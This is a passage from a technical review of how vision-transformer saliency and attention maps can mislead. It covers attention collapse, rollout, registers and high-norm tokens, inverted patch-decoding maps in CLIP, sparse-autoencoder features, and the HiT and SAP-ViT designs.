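A whole-object attention map might still be accurate if the model recognises objects by their overall shape, and Park and colleagues found some evidence that contrastive models do. They applied a Fourier analysis to the grid of patch tokens. Low spatial frequencies are broad patterns, such as a silhouette, and high frequencies are fine ones, such as feather texture. High frequencies were much weaker in the contrastive model MoCo than in SimMIM.

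That result may partly be the attention collapse measured another way. When all queries have the same attention map, the layer adds nearly the same vector to every token, and adding a constant across the grid strengthens only the lowest frequency. Two tests of behaviour give more independent evidence. Park and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's features and tested it on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs with altered textures. MoCo relied more on shape than SimMIM or a supervised transformer did. When they added noise at chosen frequencies to ordinary photographs, high-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's. Both differences shrank after fine-tuning but did not disappear.

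Global attention also seems to help a contrastive model tell images apart. Restricting MoCo's attention to a neighbourhood around each query lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on its features, though it raised accuracy after full fine-tuning. So a collapsed map can reflect how the model works, but it doesn't show that the model relies on any one part.

### A theory of collapse, and its assumptions

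*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves that contrastive training produces collapse in a simplified model with one single-head attention layer. The value matrix is fixed, so training changes only where the attention goes, and the output is an average over all patches. Each artificial image consists of areas, and all patches in an area share one feature, with noise added in the contrastive case. One "global" area has many more patches than the others, and the features of different areas are orthogonal.

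Training starts with equal attention to all $P$ patches, so an area with $C$ patches receives a share $C/P$. The global area starts with the largest share and therefore the largest gradient, so attention to it grows first. Once every query attends mainly to the global area, the two versions of an image already have similar outputs, and learning anything else would do little to reduce the loss. At the end of training, any query's attention outside the global area is at most of order $1/\mathrm{poly}(P)$, which is tiny when there are many patches. This happens even when the areas differ only moderately in size. Under masked-image training, by contrast, a hidden patch learns to attend to the visible patches of its own area, because only those contain the feature needed to fill it in.

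The theorem explains why every query gives the same map, but not why that map highlights the object. It defines the global area by size alone, and in the running example the largest area is the sky, which covers 156 patches while the bird covers 40. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attention favours objects because images that training treats as alike tend to share a foreground object and differ in background. This is plausible for real photographs, where the same blue sky can appear behind a bird or an aeroplane. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each area has its own feature.

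Huang and colleagues also tested real ViT-B/16 models. For each query patch, they took the coordinates of the patches with the highest attention, then measured the distances between these sets across queries. On 152 images, the last layer of a masked autoencoder (MAE) had clearly more varied maps than MoCo, DINO or DeiT. DeiT is a supervised classifier, so its result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' observation, although the theorem does not cover supervised training.

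### DINOv2 and DINOv3

DINO's successors add a masked-patch objective to the original training, which should reduce collapse. Zhang and colleagues saw less collapse in iBOT, which introduced this combination, but they left DINOv2 out of their comparison because it was trained on a larger dataset.

In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer transformer with the DINOv3 recipe on ImageNet. Its NMI peaked around layer 11 and then generally fell, while attention spread over longer distances. This resembles the pattern in DINO, though a falling NMI does not by itself amount to full collapse. The peak came earlier, between layers 3 and 6, in models that started with four layers and gained more during training, so "the later layers" is only a rough guide to where attention turns global.

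*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) found that attention is also local in most layers of DINOv2, where image tokens draw only on a small neighbourhood. Replacing attention in those layers with a network that processes each token separately reduced performance only slightly. If that holds generally, whole-object maps in DINOv2 come from a few layers, and a map that averages over all layers mixes local and whole-object attention.

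The heads of DINOv2 may be as alike as those of the older models. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) trained a large model with the DINOv2 method and examined the class token's attention in the last layer. Averaged over the ImageNet validation set, most of the 16 heads concentrated on the centre of the image. Photographers tend to centre the subject, so a head that followed the object in every photograph would produce the same average, but the maps for single photographs also looked alike. Adding two training terms that tied selected heads to chosen regions made the heads spread out and slightly lowered classification accuracy. The similarity between heads therefore comes from training and is not required by the architecture.

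### Outlines without labels

DINO became well known partly because its attention maps outline objects well. It trains a network to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of the same image. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of the method, reports that DINO's thresholded attention maps had a 45.9% overlap with the hand-drawn object masks in PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs, compared with 27.3% for a supervised vision transformer. Overlap here is the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area they cover.

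DINO learned without labels, so it has no species score to explain, and a clearly outlined bird in its attention map cannot be evidence of how a model identifies the species. Adding a classifier on top of DINO's frozen features does not change the attention map.

Segmentation scores do not show whether a map can distinguish one object from another if the test merges all labelled objects into one foreground. Nozawa and colleagues' baseline DINOv2 model reached an average overlap of 58.1% on PASCAL VOC in such a test. For a photograph of a dog next to a bicycle, the ideal map would cover both. Hanna and Borth (2025), in *Know Your Attention Maps*, gave a ViT-B a separate class token for every class. Without a training step that tied each token to its own class, the maps tended to have accurate shapes but the wrong class names.

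### Attention rollout on three tokens

A small case shows what rollout's repeated multiplication does to a map. Take a model with three tokens (the class token, a bird patch and a sky patch, in that order) and two layers. To keep the arithmetic short, let both layers have the same attention, already averaged over heads:

$$\bar A=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.6&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=0.5\,\bar A+0.5\,I=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.3&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

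After one layer, rollout equals $M$. The class token's row gives the bird patch 0.3 and the sky patch 0.1. The second layer multiplies by $M$ again. The new score of the bird patch, for example, is $0.6\times0.3+0.3\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.43$, and the full result is

$$R^{(2)}=MM=\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.43&0.17\\0.15&0.68&0.17\\0.15&0.19&0.66\end{pmatrix}$$

The map is the first row without its first entry, which leaves 0.43 for the bird and 0.17 for the sky. The calculation does not use any class, so deleting the output head would not change the map.

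The second layer also flattens the map. The bird patch's share of the total patch score falls from 75% after one layer to 72% after two. Continuing with the same matrix lowers it to 59% after 12 layers, with a limit of 58%. Meanwhile, the rows become more alike. After one layer, the bird patch scores 0.7 higher for the bird query than for the sky query. Each further layer multiplies that gap by 0.7, reducing it to 0.49 after two layers and about 0.01 after 12.

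The attention in this example was not collapsed, since the sky query attended more strongly to the sky in every layer. Rollout alone made the maps nearly identical. For any attention matrices, each entry of the new $R$ is a weighted average of the entries in the same column one layer earlier, so the differences between queries can only shrink or stay the same. A rollout silhouette for every query therefore does not by itself show that the model's attention has collapsed.

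Some recent work draws conclusions that rollout can't support. *CoME-VL* (2026) applies rollout to layers of DINOv3 and SigLIP2, an image model trained on captions, and describes a transition to "semantically discriminative region focus". The maps may well narrow to smaller regions in deeper layers, but showing that those regions discriminate between classes requires a map or a test that involves the classes.

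### High-norm tokens and registers

Attention maps can also have bright spots far from any object. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced many of these spots to tokens whose vectors have a high norm, or length. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that all norms stay below 100 in DINO, while a few patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model exceed 150. These high-norm tokens tend to be in plain background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models reuse such patches to store information about the whole image because overwriting them loses little information.

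They added a few registers, extra learned tokens that belong to no patch, to give the model somewhere else to store this information, and this removed the bright spots. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for DINOv2 and found that registers slightly raised its ImageNet accuracy, from 86.9% to 87.3% in the largest version.

They also repeated the tests of what high-norm tokens contain. For each model, they trained simple classifiers to predict either a patch token's position in the grid or the class of the image from that single token. The high-norm group was the 2% of tokens with the largest norms.

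| Model | Position, ordinary token | Position, high-norm token | Class, ordinary token | Class, high-norm token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DeiT III, medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |

In all three models, high-norm tokens were better than ordinary patch tokens for predicting the image's class but worse for reconstructing their own patch. Only in DINOv2 did high-norm tokens clearly contain less position information than ordinary tokens. In DeiT III and in OpenCLIP, which was trained on captioned images, even ordinary tokens contained little of it.

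Baxevanakis and colleagues corrected the original account. They found that some smaller models, including OpenCLIP's base version, also have high-norm tokens, so model size alone does not cause them. They also found that a bright spot in an attention map need not be a high-norm token. In the large DINOv2 model, the second biggest, one patch can dominate the class token's attention while having an ordinary norm.

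*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang and Dravid, 2025) traces the large norms to a small set of neurons that write extreme values into a few patch tokens in several models, including CLIP and DINOv2. Redirecting those values to an added, untrained token gave results comparable to trained registers without retraining, which makes cleaner maps possible for any published model. The paper does not settle why training produces such neurons, and Baxevanakis and colleagues still call the underlying cause an open question.

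### How a bright background patch distorts a map

Global saliency spreads a map's score over the whole object, whereas a high-attention background patch concentrates it on one empty spot. In the running example, suppose the 40 bird patches each have a score of 1 and one sky patch has a score of 10. The bird still has 80% of the total. But after the usual rescaling to between 0 and 1, the bird patches drop to 0.1 and almost disappear, and the heatmap shows one hot spot in the sky. A reader might conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

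The hot spot and the silhouette also need different remedies. Registers remove the hot spot but not the silhouette, which then becomes easier to see. Nozawa and colleagues' baseline model had registers, and its attention heads were still alike. The cleaner map may therefore look more convincing, but it is no more specific to a part of the object than the noisy one.

Registers also receive attention that the heatmap leaves out. *REDI* (2026), which ranks patches in DINOv3 by rollout and other attention scores, uses 201 tokens: the class token, four registers and 196 patches. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that 28.7% of the class token's attention in DINOv3 goes to the registers by layer 11. Readers can't see this share in a map that shows only the 196 patches and rescales their values.

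### What an attention weight supports

An attention map does support a claim about where a token read from. If the class token gives a patch a weight of 0.05 in some head, then 5% of the average that this head passes to the class token comes from the vector at that position. How much the vector matters for a class depends on its content. In a simplified model where one head feeds the output layer directly, patch $i$ adds

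$$a_i\,(w_c\cdot v_i)$$

to the score of class $c$, with $a_i$ the attention weight, $v_i$ the value vector and $w_c$ the output weights for the class. The attention map shows $a_i$ and leaves out the second factor, which can be large, zero or negative.

Suppose the class token spreads its attention evenly over the bird's 40 patches, so that $a_i=1/40=0.025$ for each. The attention map is then a perfect silhouette, which correctly shows where the class token read from. To compare the two related species, we replace $w_c$ with the difference between their output weights. Let the second factor be 10 for each of the four beak patches and 0 for the other 36. The beak then accounts for the entire difference between the two scores, $4\times0.025\times10=1$, but receives only 10% of the attention.

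Registers receive heavy attention even though their content matters little. The 2026 study of zero-ablation replaced the registers in DINOv3's base model and measured how far the last layer's attention pattern moved, using a divergence that is zero for identical patterns. The divergence was 0.183 when the registers were set to zero, but 0.002 when they were replaced with their mean values. The attention pattern thus depends on those positions holding something of the usual size and direction, but hardly on what the registers hold for a particular image. The study also found that attention to registers builds up gradually from the middle layers, while classification accuracy appears abruptly at layers 10 and 11.

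Swapping the beak for that of the related species can separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the values $v_i$. The weights may barely change while the class score falls, because the swap affects the output through $v_i$. Even then, a changed $v_i$ may not belong to a beak patch, since earlier layers may have copied information about the beak into tokens elsewhere on the bird.

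## Why a patch's score need not reflect what is in the patch

Self-attention can copy information about a bird's beak into any other token, including the token for a patch of empty sky. A map that scores the tokens of a late layer may then be brightest over the sky, even though the prediction depends on the beak.

### How evidence moves between patches

Take one attention layer and two patches, a beak and a piece of sky. Let each token hold a single number, the amount of evidence for the bird's species, which starts at 1 for the beak and 0 for the sky. Suppose each token gives 0.9 of its attention to the other and 0.1 to itself, and the value projection multiplies by 3. With the residual connection, the tokens become

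$$\text{beak: }1+3(0.1\times1+0.9\times0)=1.3,\qquad \text{sky: }0+3(0.9\times1+0.1\times0)=2.7$$

The sky token now holds about twice as much evidence as the beak token, and all of it came from the beak. If the image had a different beak whose token started at 0, both tokens would end at 0.

Patch decoding would give the sky the higher score here. Grad-CAM on late tokens and late-layer attention weights can fail in the same way, because they also score tokens after mixing. Input times gradient instead traces the calculation back to the inputs. If the target is the sum of the two tokens and the attention weights stay fixed, it assigns the full 4.0 to the beak.

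*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) measured this transfer by hiding objects. It applied patch decoding to a ViT-B/16 classifier and checked whether the correct class had the highest score in at least one patch outside the object's bounding box. This happened in 86.2% of ImageNet validation images, but in only 24.4% when the box was covered, although the background pixels were the same. Much of the class evidence in the background tokens therefore probably came from the object. Covering the box also makes the image unnatural, which could account for some of the drop.

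Some of the remaining 24.4% reflects real context. For basketballs, the classifier still detected the class in the background of 96% of images after the ball was gone, presumably because of players and courts. Convolutional networks also spread evidence because their filters overlap, but the extent varies between networks. The same measure fell from 60.8% to 14.9% in a ResNet-18, but only from 34.5% to 28.7% in a ResNet-50.

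An exact decomposition of the class score doesn't solve the problem. Some classifiers, such as Swin, have no class token and average their final patch tokens $h_i$ instead. With a linear head, the class score is then exactly the average of the $N$ patch scores:

$$y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w_c\cdot h_i+b_c\big)$$

But these scores are for final tokens, not image patches. In Swin, Karjauv found the correct class in the background of 89.2% of images before covering the object and in 35.8% after. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) restrict their maps of visual concepts to convolutional networks because vision transformers lack an inherent spatial correspondence.

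### Does the object score higher than the background?

If mixing can move evidence anywhere, patch decoding might still highlight the object in practice. Schaffer and colleagues checked this across dozens of models. For each image they averaged the patch scores $s_i$ over the object's patches $M$ and over the rest:

$$S_{\text{obj}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}s_i,\qquad S_{\text{bg}}=\frac{1}{|M^c|}\sum_{i\notin M}s_i$$

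A patch counts as part of the object if more than half of its pixels lie inside the object's mask. For a classifier, the score is the logit of the correct class, computed after the model's final normalization. A model's summary figure is the share of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is larger than $S_{\text{bg}}$. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if this share is at least 66.7% and inverted if it is below 33.3%. They call models in between "unexplainable", meaning that the map does not consistently separate object from background.

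The test images came from PartImageNet++, a set of ImageNet photographs with labelled object parts. For most models the researchers decoded the second-to-last layer, because the last layer's patch tokens have no effect on a prediction made from the class token. For DINOv2 they decoded the last layer, because its classifier also uses the average of the patch tokens.

| Model | Images where the object scores higher | Classification accuracy |
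|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.6% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 92.4% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 90.6% |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two fell in between and four were inverted. Sharpness-aware training, which optimizes for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, turned the standard ViT-B/16 from almost always aligned to almost always inverted. DeiT-S/16 and DeiT-B/16 are from the same family and differ mainly in size, yet one is aligned and the other inverted. The table also shows that a classifier's accuracy does not predict whether its map is inverted.

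Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. A logit depends on a token's length as well as its direction, so unusually long object tokens could have produced the inversion. But the share for DeiT-S/16 barely changed, at 1.3%, when they used the cosine similarity between token and class weights, which ignores length. Registers don't explain the pattern either. Adding them raised the share from 75.6% to 96.8% in the largest DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in DINOv2-L/14.

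The 63.5% for DINOv2-L/14 also combines classes that behaved differently. In the last layer, animals showed no consistent separation from the background, while other objects were aligned. One layer earlier, animals were inverted and other objects showed no consistent separation. A reader who checked a few photographs of cars would therefore learn little about how to read the same model's maps of birds.

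### CLIP's inverted maps

CLIP trains an image model and a text model to map a photograph and its caption to matching vectors in a shared space. A patch's score is the cosine similarity between its token, projected into that space, and the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a goldfinch". In CLIP-B/16, the object scored higher than the background in only 2.0% of images. The goldfinch map is therefore typically dark over the bird and bright over the sky, and a reader could easily conclude that the model recognises goldfinches by their background.

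All 26 image-text models in Schaffer and colleagues' main comparison were inverted. Earlier researchers had noticed the inversion in CLIP and mostly treated it as a fault, which they corrected by changing the last attention block. Schaffer and colleagues question whether it is a fault, since CLIP is never trained to match a patch token to a caption.

The researchers also tested whether CLIP's loss causes the inversion. That loss compares every image with every caption in a training batch at once, whereas a related method, SigLIP, judges each image-caption pair separately. The published SigLIP models have no class token, so the researchers trained one that does. Its share was 22.5%, less extreme than CLIP's but still inverted, so the effect does not require CLIP's particular loss. The inversion also does not disappear with scale. Across 29 OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP,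 the share ranged from 2.0% to 13.8% and tended to be lower with more data and longer training, with some exceptions.

In CLIP's early layers, object and background scores hardly differ, and the inversion grows with depth. ViT-B/16's aligned maps also develop gradually. We would expect this if the pattern builds up as tokens exchange information, but it doesn't prove that this mixing is the cause.

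Reversing the colours of a CLIP map would produce a plausible picture of the bird, but one no more specific than a silhouette. The reversal would also be wrong for the few images that were already aligned.

### Synthetic images with an uninformative background

High scores for background patches in a natural photograph may reflect real context, as in the basketball images. Schaffer and colleagues removed that possibility by training small transformers on artificial images of 20 by 20 pixels. Each image contained one 8 by 8 pixel object at a random position, surrounded by noise unrelated to the object. The models had 12 layers, patches of 2 by 2 pixels and tokens of length 24.

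For the classifiers, each class had its own random pattern, and its objects varied around that pattern. Combining two class counts (10 and 20), three amounts of variation and 11 noise levels gave 66 configurations. For the contrastive models, the object and a stand-in for its caption were noisy versions of the same hidden vector. Combining three signal strengths for the object, three for the caption and nine noise levels gave 81 configurations. The researchers trained every configuration with three random seeds, producing 198 classifiers and 243 contrastive models. They left out 11 contrastive models that did not converge.

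What mattered most was how strongly the object's pixels varied compared with the background's:

$$\text{ratio}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{average variance of an object pixel}}{\text{average variance of a background pixel}}}$$

| Ratio | Classifiers | Contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 1 | Mostly aligned | Mostly inverted |
| Near 1 | Mostly no consistent separation | Mostly aligned |
| Well above 1 | Mostly inverted | Mostly inverted |

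The inverted maps in the table cannot show reliance on context, because the background contained no information about the class. The contrastive training objective alone does not cause inversion either, since it mostly gave aligned maps when the ratio was near 1.

The data do not determine the outcome either. In one contrastive configuration, the three seeds produced one aligned model, one inverted model and one in between. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well, and nearly all classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy at the extreme ratios. Two more sets of experiments, one with a different kind of variation for each class and one with six-layer contrastive models, showed the same trends.

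These results are hard to apply to a particular real model because photographs have no obvious equivalent of the ratio. The experiments therefore do not explain why ViT-B/16 is aligned and DeiT-S/16 is inverted.

### One classifier, three maps

The variation between seeds suggests that equally good models can have different maps. Schaffer and colleagues prove this for a transformer small enough to analyse completely.

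The image is a row of $N$ numbers $z_1,\dots,z_N$. One randomly chosen position holds an object, and the others hold background, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Objects of class $i$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The evidence for class $i$ at position $n$ is

$$E_{i,n}=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{p(z_n\mid\text{object of class }i)}{p(z_n\mid\text{background})}$$

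With $p$ for probability density, the second fraction is how many times likelier the value $z_n$ is for an object of class $i$ than for background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds the evidence over all positions:

$$y_i=\log v_i+\beta_i,\qquad v_i=\sum_{n=1}^{N}E_{i,n}$$

The offset $\beta_i$ depends on how common the class is and how widely its values spread. A transformer with one attention layer can compute these logits exactly:

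1. The embedding turns $z_n$ into a token that holds the number 1 and the evidence $E_{i,n}$ for each of the $K$ classes. The class token holds the number 1 and $K$ zeros.
2. Every token attends equally to all $N+1$ tokens. The value projection multiplies by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number we can choose, so attention adds $\alpha v_i$ to the entry for class $i$ in every token.
3. After the residual connection, the class token holds $\alpha v_i$ and patch token $n$ holds $E_{i,n}+\alpha v_i$.
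4. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds $\beta_i$. For the class token this gives $\log v_i+\beta_i$, the best possible logit, whatever the value of $\alpha$.
5. Patch decoding applies the same head to patch token $n$, where $\alpha$ does not cancel:

$$s_{i,n}=\log\!\left(v_i+\frac{E_{i,n}}{\alpha}\right)+\beta_i$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, patches with more evidence score higher. If $\alpha$ is −1 or lower, they score lower. As $\alpha$ grows very large in either direction, all patches approach the same score. (Values between −1 and 0 can make the logarithm undefined, so the theorem leaves them out.)

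For example, suppose $\beta=0$ and three patches have evidence 6, 1 and 1 for the correct class, so $v=8$. The first patch is the object.

| $\alpha$ | Object patch | Each background patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\log 14=2.64$ | $\log 9=2.20$ | $\log 8=2.08$ |
| −1 | $\log 2=0.69$ | $\log 7=1.95$ | $\log 8=2.08$ |
| 100 | $\log 8.06=2.09$ | $\log 8.01=2.08$ | $\log 8=2.08$ |

All three models make the same prediction with the same confidence. With $\alpha=-1$, a patch's score is the logarithm of the evidence in all the other patches, so the object scores lowest because it holds most of the evidence.

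In a single image, a background value may happen to look more like the object than the object itself does, so the aligned and inverted cases hold on average. To see why, let $L(x)$ be the likelihood of a value $x$ for an object of the class divided by its likelihood for background. Let $D(x,y)$ be the score of an object with value $x$ minus the score of a background patch with value $y$, with all other patches held fixed. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ flips the sign of $D$, and it follows that

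$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_{\text{obj}}-S_{\text{bg}}\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim\text{background}}\Big[\big(L(x)-L(y)\big)\,D(x,y)\Big]$$

By step 5, $D(x,y)$ has the same sign as $\alpha\,(L(x)-L(y))$. The product inside the average is therefore nonnegative when $\alpha > 0$ and nonpositive when $\alpha \le -1$. The average is zero only if the class looks exactly like the background.

The training loss depends only on the class token's logits, which are identical in all these models, so the loss is the same whichever map a model produces. An inverted map is therefore not by itself a sign of a defective model.

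### How far the theorem reaches

Real classifiers have a linear head, without the logarithm in step 4. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm changes neither the predicted class nor the ranking of the patches, so all three kinds of map remain possible. The model does lose the exact class probabilities.

Other simplifications matter more. The model has one attention layer, and its object fills one patch. The model also requires each token to have at least one more entry than there are classes, but ViT-B/16 tokens have 768 entries for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With fewer entries, a token would have to mix evidence for different classes, which the proof does not cover. The theorem also does not show which kind of map training will produce.

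The toy model also differs from the real models in that its decoded patch tokens have no effect on the loss, so training doesn't constrain them directly. Most of the results for real models come from the second-to-last layer, whose tokens do affect the prediction. When Schaffer and colleagues decoded the last layer as well, every model stayed in the same category, though some shares changed. CLIP-B/16's share, for instance, rose from 2.0% to 14.3%.

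The experiments and the theorem concern only patch decoding. In the toy model, plain gradients, integrated gradients and covering up patches avoid the ambiguity. Each gives the same map in all three cases, because the logit $y_i$ is the same function of the image for every $\alpha$. Attention rollout also gives the same map each time, but the map is useless because attention is uniform, so every patch gets an equal score even when one patch holds nearly all the evidence.

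### What an aligned map shows about parts

ViT-B/16's 98.4% means that the object's average score nearly always exceeds the background's. It doesn't show which part of the object mattered. In the running example, the object's average is 1 for the silhouette map, 0.5 for the edge map and 0.1 for the part map, while the background's is 0 for all three, so all three count as aligned. A map that gives 1 to the 36 bird patches outside the beak and 0 to the beak would count too, with an object average of 0.9. An object that scores slightly above the background also counts the same as one that scores far above it.

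A claim about the beak requires comparing patches inside the bird, and token mixing complicates that comparison too. Even if the beak patches score highest, their tokens may contain evidence from plumage all over the body, just as the sky token in the two-patch example contained evidence from the beak. Testing the claim therefore still requires swapping the beak.

### Sparse autoencoder features

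The same problem affects maps of a model's internal features. A token is a list of several hundred numbers, and any one of them may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each token $h$ as a much longer list $f$, in which only a few entries are above zero at a time, and then reconstructs the token from that list:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h=W_df+b',\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

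The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes entries towards zero. Each entry is called a feature, and ideally it comes to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's nose. The autoencoder processes every token separately, so each feature has one activation per patch, and these activations form a map.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 11 of a CLIP ViT-B/16, expanding each token from 768 numbers to 49,152 features. To interpret a feature, they collected the images that activated it most and used its patch activations as a soft segmentation mask. The mask for a "hen" feature, for example, covers the hens in two images of different styles. But by layer 11, each token has been through 11 rounds of attention, so although the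 mask shows which tokens activate the feature, the cause of the activation may lie in other patches.

Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced activations back to the image. They took the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature at one token as the target, scored the input patches with an attribution method, usually AttnLRP, and called the resulting map the feature's effective receptive field. They used a CLIP ViT-L/14 with a separate autoencoder for each layer, trained on 500 million ImageNet patches.

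One feature, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background. Its effective receptive field highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. From their examples, they concluded that the feature requires both spilled pills and a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the activation map would see a bright patch of floor and probably dismiss the feature as noise.

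To estimate how common such cases are, Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and flagged those whose most active patches did not match their effective receptive fields. They found few before layer 9, all of them active only on the class token. The share peaked at about 14% of features in layer 22.

The 14% is a rough figure. Even if the 100 features were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. They were the first 100, and may not be typical, because Han and colleagues used Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested sets of features and tend to put the most general ones first. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels are subjective. The labels are based on the assumption that the effective receptive field is the true cause, so an error by AttnLRP could make a correctly located feature look displaced, or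 hide a displaced one.

An insertion test provides some independent support for the effective receptive fields. The researchers started with a blank image, added its original patches in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the feature's activation returned. Across the layers, ordering patches by the effective receptive field restored the activation faster than ordering them by the activation map. The gain was modest but present even for features whose activations were in the right place. AttnLRP did better than the other methods they tried, which were plain gradients, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a perturbation method.

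This test changes the image, so it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of where a feature belongs. But it compares orderings on average and doesn't show which individual features are displaced, so it cannot confirm the 14%. An ordering can also be better without being precise. If a "beak" feature is most active on a patch of sky, even a map that covers the whole bird would restore the feature's activation sooner than one that starts with the sky.

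An effective receptive field shows which parts of an image influence a feature, but not whether that feature affects the model's prediction. Lim and colleagues found that removing selected features affects CLIP's classifications. To show that a bird's beak influenced a particular prediction, we would still need evidence that the beak activates a feature and that this feature changes the class score.

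### HiT, a transformer with separate patches

Instead of tracing mixed information back to its source, one can build a model that mixes less. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, did this with the Hindered Transformer (HiT). In each layer, the class token $c$ collects information from the patch tokens $p_i$, but the patch tokens do not attend to anything. The MLP processes only the patch tokens:

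$$c_{\text{next}}=c+\mathrm{MHA}(c,\,p),\qquad p_{i,\text{next}}=p_i+\mathrm{MLP}(p_i)$$

In the two-patch example, the sky token could never receive evidence from the beak. Because nothing transforms the class token between layers, its final value is the sum of what each patch added in each layer. The linear head turns that sum into one contribution per patch. These contributions form the map and add up to the class score.

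Keeping tokens separate lowers accuracy. The base-size HiT reached 75.0% on ImageNet and 79.0% on CUB-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, while DeiT-B reached 81.1% and 84.9%. HiT still mixes some tokens by averaging two-by-two blocks of neighbouring tokens as it gets deeper, and without this step its ImageNet accuracy falls to 71.5%. The map divides an averaged token's score equally among the patches behind it, so a beak patch and the sky patch next to it can receive equal credit. Replacing the averaging with learned convolutions raised a small version's accuracy from 65.6% to 75.9%, but its tokens were no longer separate.

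Jeanneret and colleagues compared HiT's own maps with Grad-CAM and an adapted rollout on the same trained model. In an insertion test on ImageNet, starting from a blank image, the area under the probability curve was 0.57 for HiT's maps, 0.49 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for rollout. The maps also changed considerably when the researchers randomized the model's weights. On CUB-2011, the map's centre of mass fell inside the bird's bounding box in 93.4% of images, but a map of only the bird's silhouette or outline would usually pass this test too.

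HiT's patches are not fully independent either. The attention weights of all patches must sum to one, so a change in the sky can alter the weight of the beak even if the beak's token stays the same. The class token's query also depends on information added to it in earlier layers. The contributions add up to the score for the image as it is, but they do not predict how the score would change if someone removed the beak.

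Jeanneret and colleagues note that the maps show where the evidence was but not which features the model used. A high score on a beak patch could come from the beak's shape, its colour or its contrast with the sky. HiT's maps also explain only HiT, so someone who wants to understand an existing ViT-B/16 would have to replace it with a less accurate model that may rely on different evidence.

### SAP-ViT, which keeps the mixing

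*SAP-ViT* describes a less restrictive design. It leaves self-attention untouched and changes only how the model reaches its prediction. A small network gives each final patch token $h_i$ a weight $a_i$, with the weights summing to one, and a linear head scores the weighted sum:

$$y_c=b_c+\sum_i a_i\,(w_c\cdot h_i)$$

A training penalty encourages the model to put most of the weight on a few patches. As in classifiers that average their tokens, the sum is exact for the final tokens but not for the image patches.

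The design therefore adds a second step to relate the final tokens to input patches. Another network takes a patch's first and last token and estimates what the last token gained from its surroundings. For the patches with the largest weights $a_i$, the method compares this estimate with every input patch by cosine similarity and adds up the results to make the map.

Cosine similarity finds input patches that resemble the estimate, but these may not be the patches that supplied the information. One training term also pulls the estimate towards the patch's own first token, even though the estimate is supposed to represent what came from elsewhere. *SAP-ViT* therefore presents the result as an approximate association, not a causal attribution.

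SAP-ViT kept the mixing without losing accuracy. On four sets of medical images, it was more accurate than a standard vision transformer with the same configuration, reaching 99.3% on brain scans, for example, compared with 97.3%. Each map's score was its insertion score minus its deletion score, so higher is better. SAP-ViT averaged 0.216 over the four datasets, ahead of 0.143 for the perturbation method LIME, 0.132 for rollout and 0.131 for Grad-CAM. But LIME did better on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where the signs of disease can be spread out, scoring 0.248 to SAP-ViT's 0.130.

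The comparison applied LIME, rollout and Grad-CAM to the standard transformer rather than to SAP-ViT, so it does not isolate the quality of the maps. Jeanneret and colleagues warn that insertion and deletion curves from differently calibrated models are not directly comparable. Removing the training penalty also lowered the score on brain scans from 0.333 to −0.060. The good scores may therefore come as much from the model concentrating its evidence in a few tokens as from the method for tracing that evidence back to the image.

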